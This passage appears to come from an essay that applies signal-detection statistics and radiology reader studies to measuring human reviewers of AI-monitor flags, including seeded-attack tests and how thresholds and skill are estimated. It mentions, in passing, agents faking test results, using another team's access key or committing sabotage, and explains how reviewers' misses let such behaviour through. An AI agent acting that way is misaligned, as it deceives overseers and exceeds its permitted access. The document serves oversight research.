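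Equal rates could still help if all the readers misjudged how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a company considered a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm and its reviewers acted as though it were 7 times as bad, moving everyone to a single lower threshold could do more good than training the least skilled reviewers and letting everyone keep their own thresholds. Lower thresholds adjusted for each reviewer's skill would do at least as well as the single one.

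### Earlier studies that allowed only one difference

Before this work, economists usually simplified the problem by holding either skill or threshold constant. In *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2016) used 1.9 million emergency visits by US Medicare patients to study when doctors order a CT scan to look for a blood clot in the lungs. In their model, doctors order the scan if the patient's risk exceeds their own threshold. These thresholds varied widely, with an average of 5.6 percent and a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points.

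Abaluck and colleagues' main model assumes that every doctor has equally good information beyond what is in the insurance records. Doctors who scanned more patients found clots in a smaller share of their scans, which they attribute to lower thresholds. But the same decline would appear if the doctors who scanned more were less skilled. They also tried a version of the model in which the quality of this information varied between doctors, and found that it made no material difference.

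Currie and MacLeod (2014) focused on skill in *Diagnosing Expertise*. Using all births in New Jersey from 1997 to 2006, they estimated how steeply each doctor's use of cesarean sections rose with the patient's medical need, and treated a steeper slope as better diagnosis. An increase of one standard deviation in this skill was associated with 15.5 percent fewer cesareans among the lower-risk half of women and 5.5 percent more among the higher-risk half. They therefore warn that cutting cesarean rates across the board could make outcomes worse.

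Chan and colleagues describe that model as assuming equal preferences. Their description is somewhat simplified, since the model lets doctors differ in how they respond to fees and to patients' wishes, but the model does tie the slope to diagnostic skill. A company could calculate a similar slope by comparing each reviewer's decisions with the monitor's suspicion scores. This would be a risky measure of skill, because a reviewer who copied the monitor would get the steepest slope.

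### Weak points in the pneumonia study

A patient with a missed pneumonia might go to a hospital outside the VHA, or never return. This would bias the slope only if the choice of radiologist affected who came back. When Chan and colleagues kept only veterans who used VHA care more than outside care, the slope was 0.36. When they counted misses only among patients who were more likely than not to be hospitalized, and whom doctors would see again anyway, the slope was 0.20.

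The same radiologist may also read a patient's second X-ray, since a site had only about seven radiologists reading in an average month. This could bias the results, because a lenient radiologist would then be more likely to turn a return visit into a recorded miss. The check on likely hospital patients partly addresses this, because other radiologists typically read these patients' later images.

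Some of the recorded misses weren't errors, because the patient developed pneumonia only after the first visit. Chan and colleagues estimate that this happened to 2.6 percent of at-risk patients who didn't have pneumonia at that visit. Going by their average rates, such patients make up about 70 percent of the recorded misses. Late pneumonia can't explain the positive slope, because it counts as a miss only in patients who had no diagnosis, and radiologists who diagnose more pneumonia have fewer such patients. But it makes the estimates for individual radiologists too unreliable for hospitals to use in ranking staff. For 597 of the 3,199 radiologists, the calculation produced a hit rate above 100 percent, which Chan and colleagues capped at 100.

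The assignment of patients wasn't perfectly random either. In the full sample, differences in patients' recorded characteristics alone would produce a slope of 0.10, about a third of the observed slope. At the 44 better-balanced sites, they would produce a slope of only 0.02, yet the observed slope was 0.34. Chan and colleagues also tried 1,024 combinations of patient characteristics as controls, and none brought the slope near zero. Estimating the slope with a separate indicator for each radiologist instead gave 0.08. There is good evidence that the slope is positive, but its size is uncertain.

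The numbers for accuracy and miss weight depend on the bell curves and on the assumption that one number can rank every radiologist's skill. That assumption would fail if one radiologist were better at spotting faint pneumonia and another at recognizing healthy lungs. The split between skill and preferences changes little at the 44 better-balanced sites, where skill accounts for 37 percent of the spread in diagnosis rates instead of 39. However, the average miss weight rises from 6.71 to 13.03.

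Even a reliable miss weight would not explain why a radiologist chose a particular threshold. Radiologists who overestimate their own accuracy will set the wrong threshold, and in the model this will appear as an unusual miss weight. Chan and colleagues show that the same data fit a version of the model in which all radiologists weigh misses equally but some misjudge their own skill, with the less skilled tending to overrate themselves. If so, feedback on their results might change their thresholds more than a discussion of how much misses matter.

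Finally, radiologists share the diagnosis with an emergency doctor, who orders the X-ray, reads the radiologist's report and helps decide on treatment. Because patients are assigned to radiologists almost at random, the estimates still capture each radiologist's average effect on the joint decision, but they don't isolate what the radiologist saw. A radiologist who noticed every pneumonia but wrote confusing reports would look unskilled. This broader measure may even be better for AI oversight, since a reviewer who recognizes sabotage but can't explain it to investigators hasn't helped much.

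### The mirror test for AI flags

With pneumonia, it later becomes clear which undiagnosed patients had the disease. A company reviewing AI flags usually learns the truth about the escalated cases instead, because investigators establish what the agent did in those and the dismissed ones stay closed. It can therefore count each reviewer's confirmed cases but not the misses.

Let E be the share of flags that a reviewer escalates and K the share that the reviewer escalates and investigators confirm. Then K = SH and E = SH + (1 − S)F. For two equally skilled reviewers who receive flags at random,

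ΔK / ΔE = SΔH / [SΔH + (1 − S)ΔF]

By the same argument as before, this ratio lies between 0 and 1. The two tests are equivalent because every real case is either confirmed or missed, so K rises by as much as M falls. Chan and colleagues give a general version in an appendix. A negative ratio means that the reviewer who escalates more finds fewer real cases and is less skilled, while a ratio above 1 means that this reviewer is more skilled.

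Suppose A, B and a third reviewer, C, each receive 10,000 flags at random. In each batch, 500 flags are real, but the company doesn't know this. C has the same threshold as B but half the skill.

| Reviewer | Skill d' | Threshold c | Escalated | Confirmed | Real cases dismissed (unknown to the company) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | 5,239 | 489 | 11 |
| B | 2 | +1 | 466 | 250 | 250 |
| C | 1 | +1 | 789 | 154 | 346 |

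From B to A, escalations rise by 4,773 and confirmed cases rise by 239, a ratio of 0.05, which is consistent with equal skill. From B to C, escalations rise by 323 but confirmed cases fall by 96, a ratio of −0.30. The standard error of the difference in confirmed cases is about 20, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop, and C must be less skilled than B.

The ratio between C and A is 0.08, which passes the test even though A is twice as skilled, because A's much lower threshold hides the difference. The test therefore works best on reviewers who escalate at similar rates, and a pass does not prove that two reviewers are equally skilled.

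The CT scans that Abaluck and colleagues studied resemble flags because only scanned patients have a result. The tenth of doctors who scanned least scanned 1.7 percent of their patients, and the tenth who scanned most scanned 8.2 percent. The line fitted to scanning rates and results implies roughly 1.3 positive scans per 1,000 patients for the first group and 4.4 for the second, or about 0.05 additional positives per additional scan. This is compatible with equal skill, but it's weak evidence because patients were not randomly assigned to doctors.

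A company can separate skill from threshold more easily than a hospital can, because it can assign flags to reviewers at random. It should randomize within each type of flag and each shift, so that a reviewer who works nights isn't compared with one who sees different cases. If it wants one person to review all of an agent's flags, it can randomize by agent instead. Investigators also have to examine every escalation, or a random sample of each reviewer's escalations. If they pick the most alarming ones, the number of escalations confirmed for each reviewer will depend partly on which ones they picked.

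### Re-examining dismissed flags

The mirror test can reveal a difference in skill, but it can't give a hit rate, because the company doesn't know how many real cases there were. Reviewer A's record shows that at least 489 of 10,000 flags were real, and another 4,761 that A dismissed might have been. B's 250 confirmed cases could therefore be anywhere from about half of the real ones to less than 5 percent of them.

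To find out, somebody has to re-examine a random sample of the dismissed flags. Suppose the company draws 200 of the 9,534 flags that B dismissed and finds that 5 were real. Scaling up gives about 238 misses. B's estimated hit rate is then 250 out of 488, or 51 percent, and the false-alarm rate is 216 out of 9,512, or 2.3 percent. From these,

d' = z(0.51) − z(0.023) = 0.03 + 2.00 = 2.03

c = −(0.03 − 2.00) / 2 = 0.99

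Both estimates are close to the true values, but 5 cases are very few. The 95 percent interval for the hit rate runs from about 31 to 76 percent.

The sample must be random because the calculation scales it up to all the dismissed flags. If the company reread only the dismissals that still looked odd, or those where problems appeared later, it might find 5 real cases among 200 but couldn't use that rate to estimate how many there are among the other 9,334.

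Random assignment lets the company use the same 200 re-examinations more efficiently. Since all three reviewers have about the same number of real cases, the company can estimate that number from the reviewer who dismisses the fewest, here A. A random 200 of A's dismissals would most likely contain no real case, which would put the number of real cases in A's batch between 489 and about 576. B's hit rate would then be between 43 and 51 percent, and C's between 27 and 31 percent. Chance differences between the batches add several points of uncertainty. The method also relies completely on the assignment being random, so the company should re-examine some of B's and C's dismissals as a check.

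Re-examining flags is harder than re-examining pneumonia cases, because untreated pneumonia usually causes symptoms within days. A similar colleague who rereads the same log may repeat the first reader's mistake, and the company would then count a miss as a correct dismissal. The re-examiner needs more evidence than the reviewer had, such as fuller system records or an explanation from the employee who assigned the task. The re-examiner should also judge a mixture of dismissed and escalated flags without knowing which is which, because knowing that a colleague had dismissed every case could raise the re-examiner's own threshold. Seeded cases avoid this problem because the company already knows the answers, but the company can measure how much misbehavior reviewers are letting through only by sampling real dismissals.

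## Reader studies with known answers: measuring each reviewer

A company that already knows which cases are real can measure each reviewer directly by giving them all the same cases to judge. This design is routine in medicine. According to *Chapter 1 An overview of the field*, from an online textbook on measuring radiologists' performance, the US Food and Drug Administration requires such studies when it approves imaging devices. Usually about five or six radiologists interpret the same set of images, and only the researcher knows which patients are diseased. Nearly all the evidence on how well these tests work comes from medicine, so applying it to people who review AI flags is an inference.

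The right answers have to come from somewhere other than the readers. *Personal and Network Dynamics in Performance of Knowledge Workers* describes an Australian test in which radiologists read 60 mammograms. Biopsies had confirmed cancer in 20, and clear mammograms two years later had confirmed that the other 40 were normal.

Giving all reviewers the same cases ensures that nobody gets a harder caseload, and it makes comparisons more precise. Suppose two reviewers each have a d' of 2 and a c of 0, and half of the variation in their impressions is common to both. The standard error of the difference between their hit rates is about 15 percent smaller if they judge the same cases than if they judge separate ones. To match that precision with separate cases, the company would need nearly 40 percent more of them.

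### Ratings and the ROC curve

Yes-or-no decisions show a reviewer's hit rate and false-alarm rate at one threshold, while graded ratings show what those rates would be at several. Suppose a reviewer judges 50 real and 50 harmless flags, rates how suspicious each one is from 1 to 5, and also decides whether to escalate it.

| Rating | Real cases at this rating or above | Harmless cases at this rating or above | H | F |
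|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 35 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 42 | 8 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 47 | 15 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each row is a point on the reviewer's ROC curve, showing the result if the reviewer had escalated every case with at least that rating. The area under straight lines joining the points is 0.91, and calculating it requires no assumption about bell curves. The escalation decisions show which point the reviewer uses in practice. If the reviewer escalated 35 real cases and 3 harmless ones, the threshold lies between ratings of 3 and 4. A colleague who gave identical ratings but escalated 47 real cases and 15 harmless ones would have the same skill and a lower threshold.

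Some studies collect only the ratings. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* counts a rating of 3, 4 or 5 as a decision to recall the woman. That is fine for measuring skill, but if a reviewer uses 3 to mean "odd, but I'd let it go", the fixed cutoff will make them look more willing to escalate than they are. A test of thresholds should therefore collect the decision as well.

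Asking for a rating might change how people judge. Gur, Bandos and colleagues tested this in *Binary and multi-category ratings in a laboratory observer performance study* (2008), with nine experienced radiologists and 155 mammography examinations. Each radiologist gave both a recall decision and a rating from 0 to 100. If both draw on the same judgment, the point from a radiologist's recall decisions should fall on the curve from their ratings. For each radiologist, the researchers measured the vertical distance between the point and the curve, which is the difference in hit rate at the same false-alarm rate.

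The average distance was 0.016, with a 95 percent interval from −0.02 to 0.06. Four radiologists did better with the ratings, four did better with the recall decision, and one had a point exactly on the curve. Only one of the nine had a point that was a statistically significant distance from their own curve. This supports using ratings to draw the curve and decisions to find the threshold. The evidence is weaker for individual radiologists, because their intervals were about 0.2 wide on average and a real gap of several percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed.

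*Binary and non binary detection tasks* criticizes the use of ratings, arguing that readers who see an abnormality are usually very confident, often above 89 percent, and that those who don't see it are below 11 percent. Ratings that cluster at the two ends leave the middle of the curve nearly empty. This objection is strongest when the task is to spot something. A reviewer of an agent's log has often seen the unusual command but is unsure what it means, so middling ratings may be more common, though this would need to be tested.

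### Ten radiologists who read the same mammograms twice

Elmore and colleagues (1994) gave ten radiologists 150 mammograms, 27 from women with confirmed breast cancer and 123 from women who showed no sign of it during three years of follow-up. Each radiologist recommended an immediate work-up, meaning further images or a biopsy, for between 74 and 96 percent of the women with cancer and between 11 and 65 percent of the women without it.

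*Variability of radiologists' mammographic interpretations and recommendations for management* (Howard, 1994), a thesis from the same project, reports each radiologist's results, including those from a second reading five months later. d' and c can therefore be calculated twice for the same person. At the second reading, one radiologist recommended a work-up for all 27 women with cancer. Because z(1) is infinite, d' and c can't be calculated from that rate without a correction. The usual correction adds half a case to the number escalated and one case to the total, for every reader and for both real and harmless cases. This changes 27 out of 27 to 27.5 out of 28, or 98.2 percent.

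| Radiologist | H, first reading | F, first reading | d', first and second reading | c, first and second reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 57% | 1.2, 1.5 | −0.8, −1.3 |
| 2 | 93% | 65% | 1.0, 1.7 | −0.9, −0.8 |
| 3 | 96% | 40% | 1.9, 1.3 | −0.7, −0.3 |
| 4 | 96% | 64% | 1.2, 1.5 | −1.0, −0.8 |
| 5 | 89% | 41% | 1.4, 1.1 | −0.5, −0.2 |
| 6 | 85% | 44% | 1.1, 1.4 | −0.4, −0.3 |
| 7 | 78% | 30% | 1.2, 1.6 | −0.1, −0.4 |
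| 8 | 81% | 38% | 1.2, 1.3 | −0.3, −0.3 |
| 9 | 85% | 45% | 1.1, 1.2 | −0.4, −0.4 |
| 10 | 74% | 11% | 1.8, 1.8 | +0.3, +0.4 |

The radiologists largely kept their thresholds. Across the ten, the correlation between c at the first and second readings is 0.81, or 0.66 without the strict radiologist in the last row. The correlation for d' is only 0.09, but the test was too small to show who was better. With 27 cancers, the standard error of one radiologist's d' is about 0.3, as large as the spread among the ten, so the low correlation doesn't show that their skill changed. The standard error of c is about 0.16, well below the spread of about 0.4. A test of this size can therefore reveal lasting differences in threshold among readers even when it can't rank them by skill, although ten readers are too few to estimate either correlation precisely.

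The radiologists also classified each mammogram, with "suspicious for cancer" as the most serious category, which gives another point on the curve. On average, they called 64 percent of the cancers and 7 percent of the healthy women's mammograms suspicious, for a d' of 1.8. They recommended work-ups for an average of 87 and 44 percent respectively, for a d' of 1.3. The radiologists and mammograms were the same, so the difference must come from the formula's assumption that the two bell curves are equally wide. The two points are consistent with impressions from cancers spreading about 1.7 times as widely as those from healthy breasts. Measuring skill by the area under a curve drawn through both of each radiologist's points raises the correlation between readings from 0.09 to about 0.3, which is still weak.

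Radiologist 9 called only 1 percent of healthy women's mammograms suspicious, the lowest share of the ten radiologists, but recommended a work-up for 45 percent of all the healthy women, slightly above average. A reviewer of AI flags could likewise be quick to ask for an investigation but slow to pause an agent, so a company should test reviewers on the decision it cares about rather than on their general readiness to be suspicious.

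In a national sample, US radiologists also varied more in their decisions than in their skill. When 108 radiologists from 50 accredited centers read the same 79 mammograms, their sensitivity ranged over at least 40 percentage points, and the share of healthy women for whom they recommended a biopsy ranged over at least 45. The area under the ROC curve varied less, by up to 11 points, but a difference of that size still matters. An increase in area from 0.80 to 0.91 corresponds to an increase in d' from 1.2 to 1.9.

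Eight of Howard's ten radiologists later met to discuss films on which they had disagreed. One film came from a woman without cancer. Three radiologists had called it normal, two had called it suspicious, and the other five had chosen categories in between. One had missed an asymmetry near the nipple and was shocked to see it at the meeting. Another had noticed it and thought it malignant. A third had also noticed it but said, "This passes my threshold for asymmetry." Only the last two differed in threshold, but a record of the decisions would not have shown that the first had missed the asymmetry.

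### Disagreement with one's own earlier decisions

Some of the disagreement between two reviewers arises because the same person sometimes grades the same case differently on different occasions. Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026), in *From Days to Minutes*, measured this inconsistency with three physicians and three nurse practitioners. They assigned one of four grades (emergency, urgent, monitor or not an issue) to 500 readings of blood pressure, blood oxygen or weight that patients had taken at home. Three clinicians graded each reading, and each clinician also graded 20 readings repeatedly. The task resembles flag review because a device produces far more readings than anyone can act on, and a person decides which ones need a response.

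On average, the clinicians matched their own earlier grade 75.8 percent of the time and another clinician's grade 59.7 percent of the time. They therefore disagreed with themselves about 24 percent of the time and with each other about 40 percent of the time, so lasting differences between people account for only about 16 of those 40 points. This comparison is rough because the repeated readings may have been easier or harder than the rest. Kim and colleagues call the 75.8 percent a pairwise figure, but each of the 20 repeated readings appeared five times. If a match required all five grades to agree, the pairwise figure would be higher than 75.8 percent. The researchers work for the company that makes the AI system they were testing, which is a reason for caution about the system's results but matters less for the clinicians' consistency.

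Howard found that the median agreement between two radiologists on whether to recommend a biopsy was 85 percent. Between one radiologist's two readings, measured on 50 women, it was 91 percent. In both studies, people disagreed with themselves about 60 percent as often as they disagreed with each other.

The six clinicians varied widely in consistency, from 11 matches out of 20 to 19. Twenty repeats are too few to measure consistency precisely. The 95 percent interval is about 32 to 77 percent for the least consistent clinician and about 75 to nearly 100 percent for the most consistent.

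Repeated ratings can also show how much each of Metz and Shen's three sources of variation (the case, the reader and the occasion) contributes. Among only harmless cases or only real ones, the correlation between two reviewers' ratings estimates the share of variation common to all reviewers. The correlation between one reviewer's first and second ratings of the same cases also includes that reviewer's lasting reactions to particular logs.

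If these correlations are 0.5 and 0.7, then 50 percent of the variation is shared between reviewers, 20 percent is particular to each reviewer, and 30 percent changes from one rating to the next. For a reviewer with a d' of 2, averaging two of their own ratings would raise d' to 2.17, and averaging one of theirs with a colleague's would raise it to 2.31. The colleague's rating helps more because a reviewer's second rating repeats their individual reactions.

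Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) set out the general method, which psychologists call generalisability theory, in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. They report that its most important result for tests of practical work is that a person's score depends heavily on which tasks are in the test. A reviewer who does well on 20 logs about stolen credentials may do badly on logs about faked test results, so a test needs many cases of varied kinds.

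### When the threshold itself moves

In the standard model, as *Chapter 4 Ratings Paradigm* describes it, a reviewer compares every impression with a fixed threshold. Real reviewers' thresholds probably shift. A reviewer may be stricter after a run of false alarms, or more lenient late in the day.

If a reviewer's cut-off varies from flag to flag with a standard deviation of s, the measured d' and c equal the true d' and average c divided by √(1 + s²). Pooling reviewers with different thresholds shrinks d' in the same way. Suppose reviewer B has a d' of 2 and an average c of 1, and B's cut-off varies with a standard deviation of 1. B still escalates half of the real cases, but B's false-alarm rate rises from 2.3 to 7.9 percent. The formulas then give a d' of 1.41 and a c of 0.71. A colleague with those true values and a steady cut-off would produce the same rates, so no one can tell from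 the rates alone whether B is less skilled or less steady.

To separate these explanations, the company can show reviewers two logs side by side, one with a real problem and one harmless, and ask which has the problem. This choice requires no threshold, so B, with a d' of 2, should be right about 92 percent of the time however much the cut-off moves. The steady colleague, with a d' of 1.41, should be right about 84 percent of the time. Telling these rates apart takes roughly 200 pairs, so the check suits cases where the answer would change what the company does next.

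Ratings offer an easier way to look for an unsteady threshold. If a reviewer dismisses some flags rated 4 and escalates others rated 3, the cut-off is moving relative to the rating scale. Even if every escalated flag is rated higher than every dismissed one, the threshold may not be steady, because the whole scale may be moving with it. Slow drift is easier to find if each reviewer sees the cases in a different random order. The company can then compare how often a reviewer escalates early and late in the test, without differences between the cases skewing the comparison. Peh and colleagues note that examiners' severity can drift over time and needs monitoring.

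### A seeded test for reviewers of AI flags

GovAI has asked companies to publish the share of synthetic attacks that their reviewers escalate. A test that also includes harmless cases would measure both that share and each reviewer's threshold.

The company first collects transcripts of real and harmless cases. The real cases can be recorded incidents and constructed attacks, and should range from obvious to subtle. The harmless cases should be flags that the monitor raised and that fuller evidence, such as an explanation from the employee who assigned the task, has shown to be innocent. Random logs that no monitor would flag are too easy to dismiss, so including them would inflate every reviewer's d'. Someone who won't take the test writes down the right answer to each case and the reason for it before any reviewer sees the transcripts.

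The cases then enter the ordinary queue in the usual format. Reviewers should know that the queue contains seeded cases, but not which ones or how many. Testing them secretly is likely to damage trust once they find out. Whoever runs the test has to intercept each seeded case after the reviewer records a decision and before anyone pauses a system because of it.

For each case, the reviewer records a suspicion rating, then a decision, then a one-sentence explanation. Each reviewer gets the cases in a different order. After several weeks, some cases return with superficial details changed, such as file names and dates, so the company can measure consistency. The scorer then draws each reviewer's ROC curve from the ratings and calculates H, F, d' and c from the decisions. The scorer applies the half-case correction to everyone, because correcting only the reviewers with perfect scores would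 treat people differently for no good reason.

The number of cases determines how much the results can show. If n is the number of real cases, the standard error of z(H) is

√(H(1 − H) / n) / φ(z(H))

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. The same formula applies to F and the number of harmless cases. The standard error of d' is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, and the standard error of c is half of that.

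With 50 real and 50 harmless cases, an H of 0.8 and an F of 0.2, the numerator is √(0.16/50), or 0.057. Dividing it by the height of the curve at z = 0.84, which is 0.28, gives a standard error of 0.20 for z(H), and z(F) has the same. The standard error is then 0.29 for d' and 0.14 for c.

| Real cases and harmless cases, each | Standard error of d' | Standard error of c |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
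| 50 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

With 50 of each, the 95 percent interval around this reviewer's d' of 1.68 runs from about 1.1 to 2.2. Two such reviewers have to differ by about 0.4 in c or about 0.8 in d' for the test to separate them with reasonable confidence. The test can therefore distinguish reviewer A from reviewer B, whose thresholds are 2 apart, but it can't rank a team of similar people. Giving everyone the same cases lets it detect somewhat smaller differences.

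Estimates are less precise for people with extreme thresholds. A escalates 97.7 percent of real cases and half of the harmless ones, so with 50 cases of each kind, the standard errors are about 0.43 and 0.22. A also has nearly a one in three chance of escalating all 50 real cases. The correction would then put z(H) at 2.33, but the same perfect score would give 2.07 with 25 real cases and 2.58 with 100. Because the estimate after a perfect score depends mostly on the size of the test, the company should report a lower limit instead. Someone who escalates 50 out of 50 real cases probably has a true hit rate of at least 94 percent.

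Even 100 seeded cases can add substantially to a reviewer's workload. If five people shared Anthropic's 50 flags a week, each would handle about 520 a year, and the seeded cases would add about a fifth to that. If 1 percent of ordinary flags are real, the 50 seeded attacks would raise the share of real cases in the reviewer's queue to about 9 percent, which can itself shift the reviewer's threshold. Spreading the test over several years reduces this problem but delays the result. A separate test session leaves the queue unchanged, but the reviewers then know they are being tested.

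### Whether people use the same threshold in a test as at work

Howard suggests that readers might over-read in a test because somebody is checking them, or under-read because no patient depends on the answer. When asked whether they had given the study films the same consideration as their ordinary work, seven of the ten radiologists said yes, two said they had tried, and one said no. That radiologist was about as accurate as the others.

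A test also lacks outside pressures. *Community radiologists vary widely in how they interpret the same screening mammograms* reports that US women were more likely to get a false-positive result in the 1990s than in the 1980s, and mentions growing fear of malpractice suits as a possible reason. A reviewer at an AI company might similarly hesitate to stop a colleague's important training run, but would not hesitate over a practice case.

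*The "laboratory" effect* (2008) compared nine radiologists' recall recommendations in a retrospective experiment with the recommendations made for the same mammograms in the clinic. The radiologists performed better in the clinic, and their results there differed less from one another. A company that relied on a separate test session could therefore overestimate how much its reviewers' thresholds differ in everyday work.

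An Australian study by Soh and colleagues (2013), also titled *Screening mammography*, is more reassuring. Ten expert readers each reread 200 examinations that they had originally judged in the clinic. Five of them had earlier mammograms for comparison and took the test both at their usual workplace and in a laboratory. Agreement between their test and clinical decisions, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.72 in the workplace and 0.73 in the laboratory. The other five took the test only in a laboratory, without the earlier mammograms, and scored 0.69. A separate group of five readers who took one test twice under identical conditions agreed with themselves at 0.77, so most of the inconsistency between test and clinic would have appeared even if conditions had not changed.

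Accuracy was somewhat higher in the tests, which Soh and colleagues link to a possible rise in sensitivity. Their choice of cases could explain part of the difference. They planned for each set to contain ten cancers the reader had caught and ten the reader had missed, which fixes the clinical hit rate for those cancers at 50 percent. A reader who normally catches most cancers would probably do better than that on a second look, with no change in skill or threshold.

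*The Reproducibility of Changes in Diagnostic Figures of Merit* reviews 20 breast-imaging studies to test whether one imaging method's advantage over another is the same in the laboratory as in the clinic. Differences in the area under the ROC curve were the same in both settings, within the limits of chance. Differences in false-positive rates clearly were not, and relative sensitivity also varied between studies for two of the three comparisons of methods. The review compared imaging methods rather than readers, but the pattern is what one would expect if readers keep their skill in the laboratory but change their thresholds. A company could therefore measure skill in a separate session with many cases, and thresholds with a smaller number of seeded cases in the live queue.

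### Cases that reviewers recognize

Seeding fails if reviewers can tell which cases are seeded. One of Howard's radiologists had seen about a quarter of the mammograms in earlier clinical work and recognized them. Constructed attacks may be easier to spot than old films, because they can be tidier than real logs or refer to projects that don't exist.

Recognizing even a small share of the seeded attacks can greatly distort a reviewer's measured results. If reviewer B recognized a quarter of them and escalated all of those, B's hit rate would rise from 50 to 62.5 percent. B's d' would appear to be 2.3 instead of 2, and c would appear to be 0.84 instead of 1. The company would overestimate both B's skill and B's usual willingness to escalate.

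The company can check for this by asking reviewers, after they have recorded their decisions, to guess which recent cases were seeded. If they do better than chance, it can drop the cases they recognized and fix whatever gave those cases away. It will also have to keep replacing cases, because reviewers who share an office will talk about a memorable log, and Peh and colleagues point out that a test item no longer measures what it did once it circulates among candidates.

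### Cases on which experts disagree

A biopsy can show whether a patient has breast cancer, but Kim and colleagues had no comparable test for the home readings, and they describe the right level of response as inherently subjective. They scored each clinician against the other two clinicians' grades and left out the readings on which those two disagreed. This removed between 36 and 46 percent of each clinician's cases, probably the borderline ones, where a difference in threshold has the most effect. Among the remaining cases, the clinicians identified between 53 and 95 percent of those that needed a response within a day. The clinician who identified 95 percent recognized only one of eight emergencies, and so, like radiologist number 9, may have been lenient about one grade and strict about another.

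Consulting more experts doesn't necessarily produce a neutral answer. Kim and colleagues asked two physicians to regrade the 17 cases in which the AI system's grade was furthest above the clinicians' majority grade. The clinicians had graded nine of these as not an issue. Neither physician gave that grade to any of the 17, but both could read the AI's reasoning and the original grades first. The physicians may have been right, or the AI's explanation may have persuaded them. People who set the answers for a seeded test should not see the monitor's verdict or each other's answers beforehand.

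Constructed attacks avoid part of the difficulty because their builders know what the agent did and why. People can still disagree about whether the act counts as misbehavior, as they did about the agent that borrowed another team's access key. A company should therefore calculate d' and c only from cases where its written policy gives a clear answer.

Disputed cases are still worth including, but scored separately. If one reviewer escalates 35 of 50 disputed logs and another escalates 10 of the same 50, the company can see that they are applying different standards even without an agreed answer for each log. Their written explanations may show whether they disagree about the policy or about how much evidence it requires. Whoever is responsible for the policy can then decide which practice to adopt.

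## How rare cases and added explanations move a threshold

A threshold measured in one setting may not hold in another. The same reviewer can need less evidence to escalate in a test with many real cases than at work, where real cases are rare. An explanation attached to a flag can also move the threshold. Most of the evidence on the effect of rarity comes from studies of visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of baggage.

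### Rare targets in baggage searches

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in displays somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7 percent of targets when half the displays contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, as reported in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This rise in misses is called the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues found it again in 2007 with guns and knives in simulated baggage X-rays, when they cut prevalence from 50 to 2 percent. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) attributes the effect mainly to a stricter threshold. Later studies also found it in radiologists and newly trained airport screeners.

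*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which about half the trials contained a target with one in which 1 to 30 percent did. The average threshold was 1.80 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, with a 95 percent interval from 1.46 to 2.14. Average d' was 0.13 standard deviations lower, a difference that chance could explain. A standard deviation here is roughly how much people in the same condition differ, so the change in prevalence moved a typical person's threshold by more than the usual gap between two people. The true shift is probably smaller than 1.80, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

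Thresholds can also shift as prevalence changes. In a 2010 experiment by Wolfe and Van Wert, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, prevalence rose and fell in a wave over 1,000 trials. People became stricter as targets became rarer and more lenient as targets became more common, while d' did not vary with prevalence.

### How much stricter people should become

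The best threshold also rises when targets become rarer, so missing a larger share of them isn't necessarily a mistake. If the curves are equally wide and each kind of error is as harmful as before, the best threshold rises by the natural logarithm of the factor by which the odds against a target grow, divided by d'. That factor is 49 when prevalence falls from 50 to 2 percent.

*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) gives enough detail to compare this ideal with what people did. Participants looked for a tool in displays of 3 to 18 objects. The table shows average results for the ten who could not change their answers, with d' and c calculated from the published rates.

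| Displays with a tool | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

Between the top and bottom rows, c rises by about 0.8, while the formula gives an ideal rise of about 1.0. Someone whose threshold was ideal at 50 percent prevalence would therefore have set it slightly too low at 2 percent, despite missing three times as many tools.

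In AI oversight, problems are more likely when a reviewer's estimate of prevalence is out of date, for instance because a new model misbehaves more often than the last. A company can also misjudge its reviewers by testing them on one mix of cases and applying the result to another. Suppose a reviewer with a d' of 2 sets c at 0 in a test where half the cases are real, and so catches 84 percent of them. If c rose by 0.8 in the ordinary queue because real cases are rare there, the reviewer would catch only 58 percent of them. The figure of 0.8 comes from the tool search, and the shift could be quite different for people reading logs.

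### Hasty answers and unfinished searches

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that their participants were demanding more evidence. Ten other participants did the same search but could press a key to reverse their previous answer. As prevalence fell, this group missed 8, 19 and 27 percent of the tools before corrections, and 4, 10 and 10 percent after them. People had often seen the tool but pressed the "absent" key too quickly. The d' and c in the table can't show this because they are calculated from people's answers, not from what they noticed.

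Hasty answers are only part of the explanation. The false-alarm rate in the correction group still fell from 0.80 to 0.03 percent, as it would under a stricter threshold, although the higher figure comes from only about eight errors. The rise in misses from 4 to 10 percent wasn't statistically significant, but ten people are too few to rule out a real effect. When Wolfe and Van Wert also tested a prevalence of 98 percent, false alarms rose even though people didn't speed up their frequent "present" answers.

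Slips of the finger are unlikely to cause errors in slow work. Fleck and Mitroff note that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, compared with less than 3 seconds per display in their experiment. They cite a 2003 study by Gur and colleagues that found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy. If accuracy meant the area under the ROC curve, that result doesn't rule out a change in threshold, because changing the threshold moves a reader along the curve without changing the area under it.

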